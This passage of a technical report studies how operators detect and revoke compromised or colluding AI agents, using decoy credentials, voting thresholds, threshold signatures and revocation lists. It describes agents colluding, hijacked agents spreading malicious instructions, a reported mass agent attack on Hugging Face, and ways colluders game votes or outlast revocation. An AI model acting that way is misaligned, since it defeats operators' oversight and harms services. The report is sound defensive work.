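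*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rewarding agents that report suspicious behaviour, such as sellers taking turns to win bids, once an overseer has verified the report. Verification would discourage false accusations, but agents would get no reward for reporting things they can't prove, such as a peer withholding information. The paper also suggests dedicated observers that watch the agents' communications without taking part.

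### Decoy credentials

An operator can also create evidence by planting a decoy credential, a key that looks useful but that no agent has a legitimate reason to use. If an agent presents the key, the service detects this directly, without relying on a peer's accusation.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tried this against agents driven by small language models in an isolated test system. In one run, the system served a decoy key to three attacking agents and revoked each agent as soon as it first used the key, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. Most of that time passed before the agents tried the key. The system refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access.

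In a different run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy instead, and the system revoked that agent too. Using a decoy proves that an agent used a key it wasn't given, but doesn't prove hostile intent. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating decoy use as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding in a way the operator can reverse. The test system blocked an agent for 15 minutes.

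These were single runs with one artificial target, and larger models may behave differently. Decoys also catch only agents that take them, and in an earlier test an attacking agent ignored every decoy because it could reach a real key.

The records of such a trap also might not convince an outsider. The agents in the multi-agent runs identified themselves with codes computed from a secret that the service also had to hold, so the records are proof only to the service. An outside authority could check the proof only if the agents signed their requests with private keys that the service doesn't hold.

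## Speed against wrongful removal

Evidence against an agent is often inconclusive, so the designers of a removal scheme have to decide how much to require. A scheme that acts on one accusation stops attackers sooner than one that requires several, but it also removes more innocent agents. In 2008, Moore and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated traffic by comparing LEAVE, in which cars vote to ignore a suspect, with Stinger, in which a single car can silence another by accepting a temporary silence itself.

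### LEAVE and Stinger in the same traffic

The simulation had 150 cars, each with a radio range of 300 metres, driving at 60 km/h through a model city of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres. Each run lasted 200 seconds. The researchers measured how long an average honest car spent within range of a misbehaving car it had not yet blocked (its vulnerable time), what percentage of its honest neighbours it ignored, and how many messages it received.

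With one misbehaving car, the vulnerable time depended heavily on how close other cars had to be to notice the misbehaviour:

| Maximum detection distance | LEAVE | Stinger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 200 m | 11.4 s | 4.1 s |
| 100 m | 25.8 s | 8.6 s |

Without either protocol, the vulnerable time was 29.8 seconds. At 100 metres, LEAVE barely reduced it (the paper also gives LEAVE's result as 25.3 seconds), while Stinger cut it by more than two-thirds.

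Stinger was fast, but false accusations led cars to ignore more of their honest neighbours. With perfect detection, an average car ignored only 0.3% of them. That figure rose to 12% when cars had a 5% chance of making a false accusation per minute of interaction. It reached 18% if cars passed each sting on once and 20% if they did so twice, although passing stings on also shortened the vulnerable time. LEAVE tolerated false-alarm rates of up to 10%, since a mistaken car seldom found enough others to support it. Moore and colleagues add that this holds only if the false alarms are uncorrelated. Missed-detection rates of up to 10% made almost no difference to either protocol.

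The researchers then raised the number of attackers to as many as 15, or 10% of the cars, with a detection distance of 200 metres. Cars using Stinger ignored 2.8% of their honest neighbours when the attackers only sent false safety messages, and 21.2% when the attackers also stung every honest car they met. But each sting also made nearby cars ignore its sender, so the vulnerable time fell. An attacker who wants drivers to believe false messages therefore does better not to sting honest cars.

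The finding that LEAVE excludes fewer honest cars under attack applies only to attackers who accuse their neighbours without coordinating. The researchers didn't simulate coordinated attackers because they considered it obvious that a roaming group with more members than the voting threshold could remove every honest car.

Stinger also performed better in heavy traffic. With ten attackers, denser traffic lengthened the vulnerable time under LEAVE and slightly shortened it under Stinger. Denser traffic also increased LEAVE's message load, because every car that notices an attacker sends warnings, whereas usually only one car sends a sting. When attackers only sent false safety messages, Stinger needed fewer messages than LEAVE if cars passed each sting on at most once. Passing stings on added many more messages, each requiring a signature check, when attackers abused the protocol. With 15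 attackers doing so, each car received 65 messages if nobody passed stings on, 311 if cars did so once and 588 if they did so twice.

A year earlier, Raya and colleagues had found that LEAVE generally worked better in denser traffic. Very dense traffic made the results slightly worse only on the freeway, possibly because more radio messages collided. In the city, faster traffic also helped, because cars met more neighbours and could collect more accusations.

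The difference may come from what the cars could detect, though neither paper tests this explanation. In the 2007 simulations, every honest car within radio range recognised the attacker, but in the 2008 density tests, only those within 200 metres did. If cars are spread evenly, a circle with a radius of 200 metres contains (200/300)² = 44% of the cars within 300 metres, which is less than the majority that LEAVE needs. In light traffic, a majority will sometimes be close enough by chance, but in heavy traffic the share stays nearer 44%. For a radius of 100 metres, the expected share is 11%.

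Voting was also slower outside simulations. Moore studied an organisation whose volunteers voted on whether suspected websites were phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The votes took longer and covered fewer sites than companies' own checks. A few volunteers were far more active than the rest, which left the vote open to manipulation.

### Combining the two protocols

Moore and colleagues propose a hybrid in which cars vote when there is time and sting when there isn't:

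1. A car uses LEAVE as long as voting is fast enough for the danger at hand. A warning about an accident two kilometres ahead leaves more time than one about an accident 200 metres ahead.
2. If voting would take too long, the car switches to Stinger. Its neighbours ignore both the accuser and the accused but keep counting votes.
3. If the votes against the accused reach LEAVE's threshold, the neighbours start listening to the accuser again.

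Different cars can use different protocols. A car running LEAVE that receives a sting ignores both cars named in it, and can still vote against others.

The hybrid penalizes a correct accuser less, because the accuser regains its place once others confirm the charge. It does less for a wrongly accused car, because it has no step to clear that car before the sting lapses. Moore and colleagues did not test the hybrid, and they note that it may be hard for a car to estimate how long a vote will take.

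An operator of AI agents could adapt the idea by suspending an agent after one accusation and restoring it unless others confirm the accusation within a set time. The disruption would depend on how many accusations are false.

### Why most accusations can be wrong

Even accurate observers will mostly accuse honest agents if compromised ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised, and each observer recognises 90% of compromised agents but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one observer checks each agent, the observers will flag, on average, 9 compromised agents and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 honest ones. So 9 of 58.5 accusations, or about 15%, are right.

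Now suppose that ten observers watch each agent and make their mistakes independently. The probability that at least m of them accuse it is

P(m) = Σ C(10, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(10 − j), summed from j = m to 10

Here q is the chance that one observer accuses the agent, which is 0.9 if the agent is compromised and 0.05 if it is honest. C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j observers from ten. The results vary greatly with the number of accusers required:

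| Accusers required | Compromised agents removed (of 10) | Honest agents removed (of 990) | Removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 of 10 | 10.0 | 397 | 2.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 5 of 10 | 10.0 | 0.06 | over 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 7.4 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

If any one observer can remove an agent, adding observers greatly increases wrongful removals, because each is another source of false alarms. Under the suspension rule suggested above, about 40% of honest agents would temporarily lose access at some point. Requiring five accusers is enough to make nearly every removal correct, and requiring nine would mainly let compromised agents stay.

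The extra accusers take time to arrive. Suppose that every observer eventually notices a compromised agent, after ten minutes on average, and is equally likely to do so in any minute until then. The first of ten observers notices after an average of 10/10 = 1 minute. The third does so after

10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 ≈ 3.4 minutes

and the fifth after about 6.5. An agent making 100 unauthorised calls a minute would make about 550 more calls before the fifth accusation than before the first. That may be acceptable if the calls only read public web pages, but not if they transfer money.

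The "suicide" protocol, in which an accuser permanently gives up its own place, handles honest mistakes badly. With one observer per agent, the 49.5 false accusations would remove both the accused and the accusers, or 99 honest agents. The 9 correct accusations would also remove 9 honest accusers, so the system would lose about 108 honest agents to remove 9 compromised ones. Clulow and Moore intended the protocol for accusers with conclusive evidence, and the penalty would give observers good reason to wait for such evidence.

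### When observers share their mistakes

Accusations from five agents are strong evidence against a peer only if the five don't all make the same mistake. Observers built on one language model may all misread an unusual but harmless message in the same way, and using different models only partly solves this. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

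A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote count didn't show which one.

Researchers can express shared errors as a loss of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err together, the number of effective votes is

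effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so the judges might do better on clearer cases.

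More capable models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten judges based on five smaller models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made their ten votes worth about 3.5 independent ones.

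Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of three leading models from different companies. An operator who wants varied observers may have to accept some that are individually worse.

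None of these tests asked models to accuse other agents, but a simple calculation shows what similar correlations would do to the earlier example. Suppose that in 20% of cases all ten observers reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and that in the rest they judge independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.2. If removal requires five accusers, the probability of removing an honest agent is

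0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.000064 ≈ 0.010

The system would remove about 10 honest agents and 9.8 compromised ones, so only half its removals would be right. With a correlation of 0.39, the proportion of correct removals falls to a third. Raising the threshold to nine accusers doesn't help, because the shared mistakes produce ten accusations at once. With a correlation of 0.2, the system would still remove about 10 honest agents, but only 7.7 compromised ones.

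Other patterns of shared error would give different figures. Hossain and colleagues found that a majority's reliability depends both on how correlated the judges' errors are and on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend testing judges on a small set of cases with known answers before choosing a voting rule. An operator could likewise test its observers on agents it knows to be honest or compromised.

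### When one message hijacks many agents

An attacker can also create a dishonest majority by hijacking agents that were honest when the vote was designed. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes attacks in which a hijacked agent repeats the malicious instructions in its own messages, spreading them to the agents that read those messages. If ten observers read the same infected message, some may stop reporting the attacker or start accusing honest agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard guarantees for voting among unreliable machines assume a fixed number of bad ones. Among language-model agents, that number can grow during an attack.

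How far false information spreads depends partly on which agents communicate with each other. In the experiments of *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), unsupported claims spread least when agents formed a ring and most when a few well-connected agents served as hubs. Between the first and second rounds, the rate at which agents adopted false claims rose from 16.7% to 18.1% in one scenario with a corrupted judge, but fell from 11.7% to 8.6% under a coordinated attack.

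*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) discusses research which found that moderately sparse connections can suppress errors while letting useful information through. For local exclusion, however, sparser connections also mean that fewer peers witness an agent's behaviour. An agent that exchanges messages with only two others can't have five first-hand accusers.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that designers can't assume an honest majority, although it was not a test of a voting protocol.

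### How many dishonest voters a system can tolerate

A simple majority of honest agents isn't always enough to reach agreement. Suppose agents A, B and M must all reach the same decision about a suspect. A tells B that it votes for removal, but M tells B that A voted against it. If the votes are unsigned, B can't tell whether A gave two different answers or M is lying. This is a case of the Byzantine generals problem, in which dishonest agents can tell different things to different agents. Solving it without signatures requires more than two-thirds of the agents to be honest, so a group of ten can tolerate three dishonest agents.

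If the agents sign their votes, B can ask M for A's signed vote, and M can't forge one. Moore and colleagues, writing about sensor networks, explain that the two-thirds requirement applies when members lack evidence that everyone can verify. Otherwise, a simple majority is enough, so a group of ten agents could tolerate four dishonest members. Signatures prevent agents from misreporting each other's votes, but the votes can still be wrong.

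In some tests, groups of language models appear to tolerate more malicious agents than the two-thirds limit allows. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven agents could still agree on correct answers to school mathematics problems when as many as six were malicious. An honest agent can check such an answer by solving the problem itself, so it depends less on what the others tell it. It cannot check in this way whether another agent deliberately withheld a warning.

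In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents often failed to reach a valid agreement within the time allowed even when none was malicious, and larger groups did worse. Adding one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones mostly prevented agreement and rarely produced a corrupt agreement. If a vote on removal stalled in this way, the attacker would keep its access. The experiments covered one kind of malicious behaviour and two sizes of model from a single family, so other agents may do better or worse.

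Attackers also don't need a majority of the whole system if only nearby agents vote. In the 2008 traffic simulation, an average car would have had about seven others within radio range if the cars were evenly spread. Fifteen attackers made up 10% of all cars, but by driving together they could have outnumbered the honest cars around almost any victim. LEAVE's resistance also depends on the honest cars accusing the attackers. Raya and colleagues calculate that attackers must make up about 71% of the neighbourhood to exclude honest cars if both sides accuse each other, but only more than half if the honest cars don't accuse them.

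Choosing voters at random from the whole system makes it harder for dishonest agents to arrange a local majority. If 10% of agents are dishonest, a random panel of five has a dishonest majority about 0.9% of the time. But someone has to draw the panel fairly, and its members need evidence about an agent they may never have interacted with.

Random selection doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, since an attacker with enough false identities will fill most of the panels. If a system has 100 honest agents, one person who registers 101 more controls a majority. Giving each owner a single vote would remove that advantage if somebody verifies who owns each agent and owners can't easily create new accounts.

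### What five colluding agents can do

Suppose five agents in a network of 100 are colluding. If four votes are enough to remove an agent, the five can expel all 95 honest agents, one after another, without losing any of their own. The honest agents can use the same rule against the attackers, but four of them must recognise an attacker before the attackers have removed too many honest agents.

Under the "suicide" protocol, the five compromised agents can remove at most five honest agents, and are themselves removed in doing so. If honest agents detect all five first, the network loses the five honest accusers instead. Either way, 90 honest agents remain, as long as each note reaches the whole network and no honest agent makes a mistake.

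Raising the voting threshold to six doesn't fully protect honest agents, because the five colluders need only one mistaken accuser to join them. If ten honest observers watch each honest agent and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing it, at least one will do so in about 40% of cases, so the colluders could remove about 38 of the 95 honest agents. With a threshold of eight, they would need three mistaken accusers and could expect to remove only about one honest agent. At that threshold, ten honest observers who each recognise a compromised agent 90% of the time would still have a 93% chance of removing each colluder.

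A threshold of eight is therefore reasonable against five colluders, but only if the attacker can't add more. With three more identities, the attacker could reach the threshold without any honest agents making mistaken accusations. Under the "suicide" protocol, three more identities would let the attacker remove three more honest agents.

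## What a single revoking authority costs in delay and trust

Colluding agents can't outvote a central authority, however many identities they create, but they can overload it with reports. Anyone who gains control of the authority can also expel any agent or protect it from removal. More staff, faster software and better distribution of decisions can relieve the overload, but they don't protect against an authority that makes mistakes, gives in to pressure or has an intruder in its systems.

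### When reports arrive faster than decisions

Suppose an authority can investigate 100 reports an hour and normally receives 90. In the simplest queueing model, reports arrive at random and the time each investigation takes varies at random too. The average time from a report's arrival to a decision is then

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (100 − 90) = 0.1 hours

or six minutes. With 50 reports an hour it would be just over a minute, and with 99 it would be an hour. An authority with little spare capacity is therefore slow even while it keeps up.

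Now an attacker adds 30 false reports an hour. The authority receives 120 and the queue grows by 20 every hour, so a report that arrives t hours after the attack began waits about

wait = (120 − 100) × t / 100 = 0.2t hours

After a day of the attack, 480 reports are waiting and a new one waits 4.8 hours. During those 4.8 hours, an agent making 100 unauthorised calls a minute makes 28,800. If the attacker then stops, the queue shrinks by 10 reports an hour and takes two days to clear.

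The authority can save work by merging reports about the same suspect into one case, but that doesn't help if each false report names a different honest agent. It can handle the most serious accusations first, but the attacker will then make serious accusations. A quota for each reporter works only if reporters can't register again under new names. Suspending every suspect as soon as a report arrives would remove the time spent in the queue from the exposure window, but it would also let the attacker suspend 30 honest agents an hour.

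### Verifiers that can't get an answer

Once the authority has decided to revoke a vehicle, the decision still has to reach the verifiers. Brecht and colleagues expected cars to pass revocation lists to one another, and cite simulations in which a single roadside unit supplied the area of Zurich within a few hours. The European standards that Tesei and colleagues reviewed in 2020 had no way to tell vehicles that another vehicle had been revoked. The authorities only refused to issue it new certificates. Because a car could load three months' supply in advance, other cars could go on trusting it for that long after the authorities knew it was misbehaving.

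A verifier that can't obtain a credential's current status can either accept the credential anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). For many years, web browsers faced this choice when they used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check a website's certificate with the authority that issued it. When no answer came, browsers generally failed open, which kept websites working during outages but made the check nearly useless against a capable attacker. Someone who can impersonate a website usually controls part of the browser's connection and can also block the status query.

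If browsers had failed closed, refusing a connection whenever a certificate status query went unanswered, every website would have depended on its certificate authority's servers. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority, answered more than 140,000 status queries a second at its peak in early 2025. A ten-minute outage at that rate would have left more than 84 million queries unanswered, and browsers would have refused the connections that depended on them. An attacker could then have taken many websites offline by attacking one service.

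When a service can't check whether an agent's credential has been revoked, it can decide whether to fail closed, meaning refuse the request, based on what the agent asks for. If the status service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a payment service that fails closed loses about 43 minutes of business a month, which may be acceptable to avoid paying a hijacked agent. Failing closed is probably not worthwhile for a service that only hands out public documents.

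### Why the web retired status queries

Live checks had drawbacks even when the servers answered. *CRLite*, published by Firefox maker Mozilla in August 2025, reports that a status query delayed a new connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. The queries also showed the certificate authority which websites people visited, and because browsers usually sent them unencrypted, anyone watching the network could see this too. Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for ending the service. It did not deliberately keep such records, but Aas points out that it could have kept them by accident or a court could have compelled it to collect them.

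A similar leak would matter between companies that use AI agents. If a supplier's server asks a buyer's identity provider about an agent's token before every request, the provider learns when and how often the agent deals with that supplier. Inside one company this is harmless and may be useful, but an outside authority that answered queries for a whole industry would learn which companies trade with each other.

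In *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, DeBlasio (2026) announced on behalf of a Chrome team that it expected support for OCSP to shrink further. The CA/Browser Forum had made OCSP optional for certificate authorities about two years earlier. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. Google's certificate authority planned to follow, but postponed the date to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop relying on OCSP queries (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

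Firefox now downloads revocations in compressed form and checks certificates on the user's device. The roughly 3,000 lists that certificate authorities publish total 300 megabytes, too much for a browser to fetch every day. Mozilla's system, CRLite, requires about 300 kilobytes a day, sent as a 4-megabyte snapshot every 45 days with small updates in between. It uses two layers of filters related to the Bloom filter described earlier. Public logs list the certificates in use, so Mozilla can work out in advance which valid ones the first layer would wrongly mark as revoked, and the second layer corrects those errors. As the share of checks using CRLite rose from 0% to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla enabled CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, planned to stop OCSP queries for the most basic type of certificate in Firefox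 142, and has since been bringing CRLite to Android.

Chrome sends its users a hand-picked list of about 35,000 revocations, about 1% of the 4 million in force. Mozilla objects that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones, because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason and the reasons given are often ambiguous. The same objection applies to Brecht and colleagues' proposal that cars with little memory keep only the most severe revocations. The proposal would work only if the authority labelled the revocations well.

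Firefox fetches updates to its list of revoked certificates every 12 hours. An agent making 100 calls a minute could make 72,000 in that time, so a list for agents would need far more frequent updates. Firefox's method also relies on a complete public record of valid certificates, and companies don't publish their agents' credentials. Revocations also come in bursts. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which could expose web servers' private keys, raised the proportion of revoked certificates from about 1% to 11%. A flaw in a widely used agent framework could cause a similar rise in revoked agent credentials, when verifiers most needed the list.

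### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's official investigation for the Dutch interior ministry. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the company's records. Staff revoked the false certificates they found that day, then others on 21 and 27 July. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident.

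DigiNotar had missed a certificate for google.com. In August someone used it to intercept traffic meant for Google, affecting 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A user in Iran made the attack public on 28 August by reporting a warning from Chrome, which made extra checks on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after detecting the breach. In *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised the company for not immediately telling its customers or the government about the attack.

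The DigiNotar case shows why an authority may be unable to clean up after an attack on itself. It isn't an example of wrongful removal, because the intruder issued false certificates and did not revoke genuine ones. The intruder had full control of all eight servers that issued certificates, which also held the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the logs had been tampered with, so a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that nothing had happened. DigiNotar identified 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more, and it could not add unknown certificates to its revocation list. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, it changed its status server to recognise only certificates known to be valid. Investigators could estimate the number of victims because that server had logged the addresses of victims' browsers when they queried it. Let's Encrypt later considered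 this kind of record too risky to create.

Others had to remove DigiNotar itself. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. But removing an authority harms everyone who holds its valid certificates. Microsoft was preparing an update that would block websites using DigiNotar certificates, and delayed it in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request (Forstrom, 2011). The government needed the time to replace its own certificates. Dutch users who wanted protection sooner had to install the update manually.

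A captured authority could also expel honest members. Brecht and colleagues warn that an attacker who hacked the US vehicle system could cause "widespread illegitimate revocation of devices". They saw no direct danger to life, because the system only warns drivers and a car without it is no less safe than an ordinary one. An AI agent that approves payments or controls machinery is different, since people may rely on it to finish tasks it has started.

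### Dividing the power to revoke

In the vehicle design, an attacker who captured the misbehaviour authority would still need data from four other bodies, which can cap the number of requests they answer. If the cap were 1,000 cars a day, the attacker would need more than eight years to revoke 1% of the 300 million vehicles. But under the same cap, the authority would need 100 days to remove 100,000 hijacked cars. The other bodies can confirm only that a request is authentic and don't examine the evidence against the car, so they would pass on an honest mistake by the authority.

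The duties also have to belong to separate organisations. DigiNotar ran eight certificate servers in one network, and one intruder took all of them.

A system can also limit which devices each authority can revoke. In the US design, each certificate names the series of revocation lists that can revoke it, so an attacker who captures the issuer of one series can't revoke devices that belong to another. Brecht and colleagues add that a single central body might hesitate to revoke some devices for fear of liability, whereas the authority responsible for a fleet would have the standing to act. The drawback is that cars need several lists, which a central store bundles into one file. Companies could divide responsibility for AI agents the same way, letting each marketplace revoke only the credentials it issued.

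A compromised authority must also be removable. In the vehicle system, the root certificate authority can revoke the misbehaviour authority, and a group of electors can revoke the root. Each elector signs a ballot to endorse or revoke a root certificate or another elector, and every car checks that enough valid electors have signed. The system should have 2n + 1 electors to survive n simultaneous failures, so five can cope with the loss of two. The electors can use different signature algorithms, so that one mathematical breakthrough doesn't defeat them all. They don't review the removal of individual cars. If an attacker compromises a majority of the electors, the rest are too few to vote the attacker out.

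### Requiring three signatures out of five

The same idea can protect individual revocations. In a threshold signature scheme, several bodies hold shares of one private key, much as sensor nodes hold shares of a secret. Suppose there are five bodies and the threshold is three. Each body that agrees to a revocation uses its share to compute a partial signature. Any three partial signatures can be combined into a complete signature without anyone having to assemble the private key. Verifiers check the result with a single public key, as they would any other signature.

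An attacker needs three of the five bodies to expel an honest agent. It also needs three to protect a guilty one, because the two remaining bodies can't reach the threshold. In general, if m of n signatures are necessary, an attacker must control

m bodies to expel an agent, and n − m + 1 to shield one

Requiring four of five would make wrongful removal harder, but an attacker with only two bodies could then block any revocation.

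The threshold also determines what happens during outages. Suppose that, at any given time, each body has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control and, separately, a 5% chance of being offline. If these failures are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Attacker can expel anyone | Too few bodies online to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | under 0.0001% |
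| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.0001% | 23% |

Requiring three of five authorities to approve a revocation is better than relying on a single authority, for both delay and trust. But the figures assume that the five fail independently, and if they run the same software on the same cloud service, they could all fail together.

Having the five bodies judge each report independently takes more work than giving them separate keys. If all five investigate every report, 100 investigations an hour settle only 20 reports, and the queue described above grows much longer. If four of them endorse the first one's findings without investigating, they save that effort and still protect against a stolen key, but the first body's mistakes also get the three required signatures. A sensible compromise might be to let one body suspend agents quickly but require three signatures to make a removal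 permanent.

### Logs, ledgers and gossip

Tesei and colleagues point out that if a certificate authority is compromised, nobody can vouch for the contents of its revocation lists. A public log addresses this by recording who revoked which credential and when. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. Readers can compare the latest hash to detect whether the authority is showing them different versions. The web already has public logs of issued certificates, and Chrome requires signed proof of logging before it accepts certificates from publicly trusted authorities. The intruder at DigiNotar could erase evidence inside the company's network, but a log kept outside that network would have preserved it.

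A log helps the victim of a wrongful revocation prove it, if somebody is monitoring the log. It also discourages wrongful revocations by an authority that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't prevent them. Companies may object that a public record of revoked agents would reveal to competitors which agents they use and when they have had a security problem. Publishing only hashes of the credentials would hide much of this, though not the number or timing of the revocations.

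Tesei and colleagues stored vehicle revocations on a distributed ledger, a database that many computers maintain jointly. When a car receives a message, it looks up the sender's certificate on the ledger. The researchers allowed 25 milliseconds for this check, and they report that in laboratory tests the time it took didn't depend on how many certificates had been revoked. But a misbehaviour authority still decides which certificates to revoke, and if an attacker took control of it, the ledger would store the attacker's decisions.

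Chotkan, Decouchant and Pouwelse (2022), in *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity*, object that ledgers are slow, raise privacy problems and require devices to keep synchronising data. Some also depend on a group of operators, which brings back a central authority. They wanted people to hold digital identities that no platform could cancel at will, so they designed a system that spreads revocations by gossip, meaning that each device passes them on to its neighbours:

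1. An issuer signs a numbered set of hashes identifying the credentials it has revoked.
2. It sends the set to its neighbours in the network.
3. Each device keeps its own register of the issuers it trusts. It stores and forwards a set only if the issuer is in the register.
4. When someone presents a credential, the device checks it against the stored sets, without needing a connection.

Under ideal conditions gossip is fast. If every agent that has received a revocation passes it to one new agent each second, it reaches 1,000 agents within ten seconds. Chotkan and colleagues simulated their protocol and concluded that it could serve a whole country, but they assumed that attackers can't suppress others' messages. An attacker who surrounded a verifier with its own agents could block revocations from reaching it, and the verifier would fail open without detecting that it had missed any.

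Gossip replaces the central distributor but not the issuer. An issuer can revoke only the credentials it issued, which limits the damage if someone captures it. But if a criminal company issues credentials to its own agents and never revokes them, other companies can only stop trusting that issuer altogether, as browsers did with DigiNotar. That is reasonable against a criminal company. The choice is harder when an issuer serves a thousand customers and is slow to act against one of them, because distrusting the issuer would shut out the agents of all the others too.

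### Appeal and reinstatement

Divided authority and public logs make wrongful removals less likely or easier to discover, but they don't restore an agent that was wrongly removed. In the US vehicle system, a manager sets guidelines for reviewing revocations so that they are correct and fair. Brecht and colleagues considered letting a revoked device return by taking its enrolment certificate off the blacklist, but they advise strongly against it. Making the device repeat its secure set-up is safer because a car that is still compromised can't regain access that way. However, if an attacker wrongfully revoked 3 million cars, someone would have to wipe and re-enrol every one.

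The owner of a removed AI agent can easily reinstall it from a clean copy and request new keys. Issuing new keys is also the quickest way to reverse a mistaken revocation, since verifiers with an old revocation list would keep rejecting the old credential. The hard part is deciding which agents should get new keys. Suppose an authority has removed 10 honest agents and 10 compromised ones, and a review body judges 90% of appeals correctly. If all 20 owners appeal, it restores 9 honest agents and 1 compromised one. That is a good result, but an attacker loses nothing by appealing every time, so a backlog of appeals can form.

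A review of a revocation is useful only if the reviewers did not make the original decision and can see the evidence. Showing that evidence to the agent's owner may reveal how the authority detects misbehaviour, including any decoy credentials it uses. Withholding it would protect those methods but leave an honest owner with nothing specific to answer.

### Who could revoke another company's agent

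On the web, each certificate authority revokes only the certificates it issued, and a few browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Google applies the Chrome Root Program's policy at its sole discretion and can remove an authority that breaks it from Chrome's trusted list. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to browser makers would be the large services that many agents need, such as marketplaces, code repositories and payment networks. These services could refuse every credential from an issuer that doesn't act against its bad agents. They have the leverage to do this and a reason to, since bad agents harm them. But some of them run agents that compete with the ones they would be judging.

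Recent proposals mostly avoid giving a single authority the power to revoke agents' credentials. SAGA, the registry that Syros and colleagues built in 2025, leaves deactivation to each agent's owner. South's 2025 white paper describes security notices that companies can send one another, but a notice is only a claim by its sender. If the receiving services act on notices automatically, one false notice could suspend a competitor's agent at all of them, but investigating first lets a compromised agent keep its access for longer. Chan, Wei and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual agents, which would show which agent an accusation concerns but leave open who should judge it.

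In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues conclude that once agents cross company boundaries, control shifts from the company that deployed them towards shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. They identify gaps that neither single companies nor voluntary coalitions can close, but don't recommend how governments should respond.

An industry body could use the three-of-five scheme, with competing companies holding the shares. Any three of them could then expel the agents of a fourth, so it would be safer to give some shares to organisations with no agents of their own, such as an auditor or a consumer group. Somebody would have to pay these organisations to investigate, and companies outside the industry body might not accept its decisions.

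A government acting as the revoking authority could compel companies to take part and let them appeal to the courts. But its orders would apply only within its borders, and it would have interests of its own. In 2011 the Dutch government took operational control of DigiNotar, a compromised certificate authority, to limit the damage, while its ministries still depended on DigiNotar certificates that Microsoft was about to block.

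## Does revocation stop everything the agent set in motion?

Revoking an agent's credential disables only that credential. Sub-agents that the agent started may have their own credentials, and services may have stored its permissions. If a payment service checks the credential only when it accepts a job, a payment the agent scheduled for noon may go out even though the operator revoked its access at eleven. The agent's owner may also start another copy under a new name. Local exclusion prevents none of this, and it also leaves the agent's own credential working.

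### Actions that go ahead after a stop

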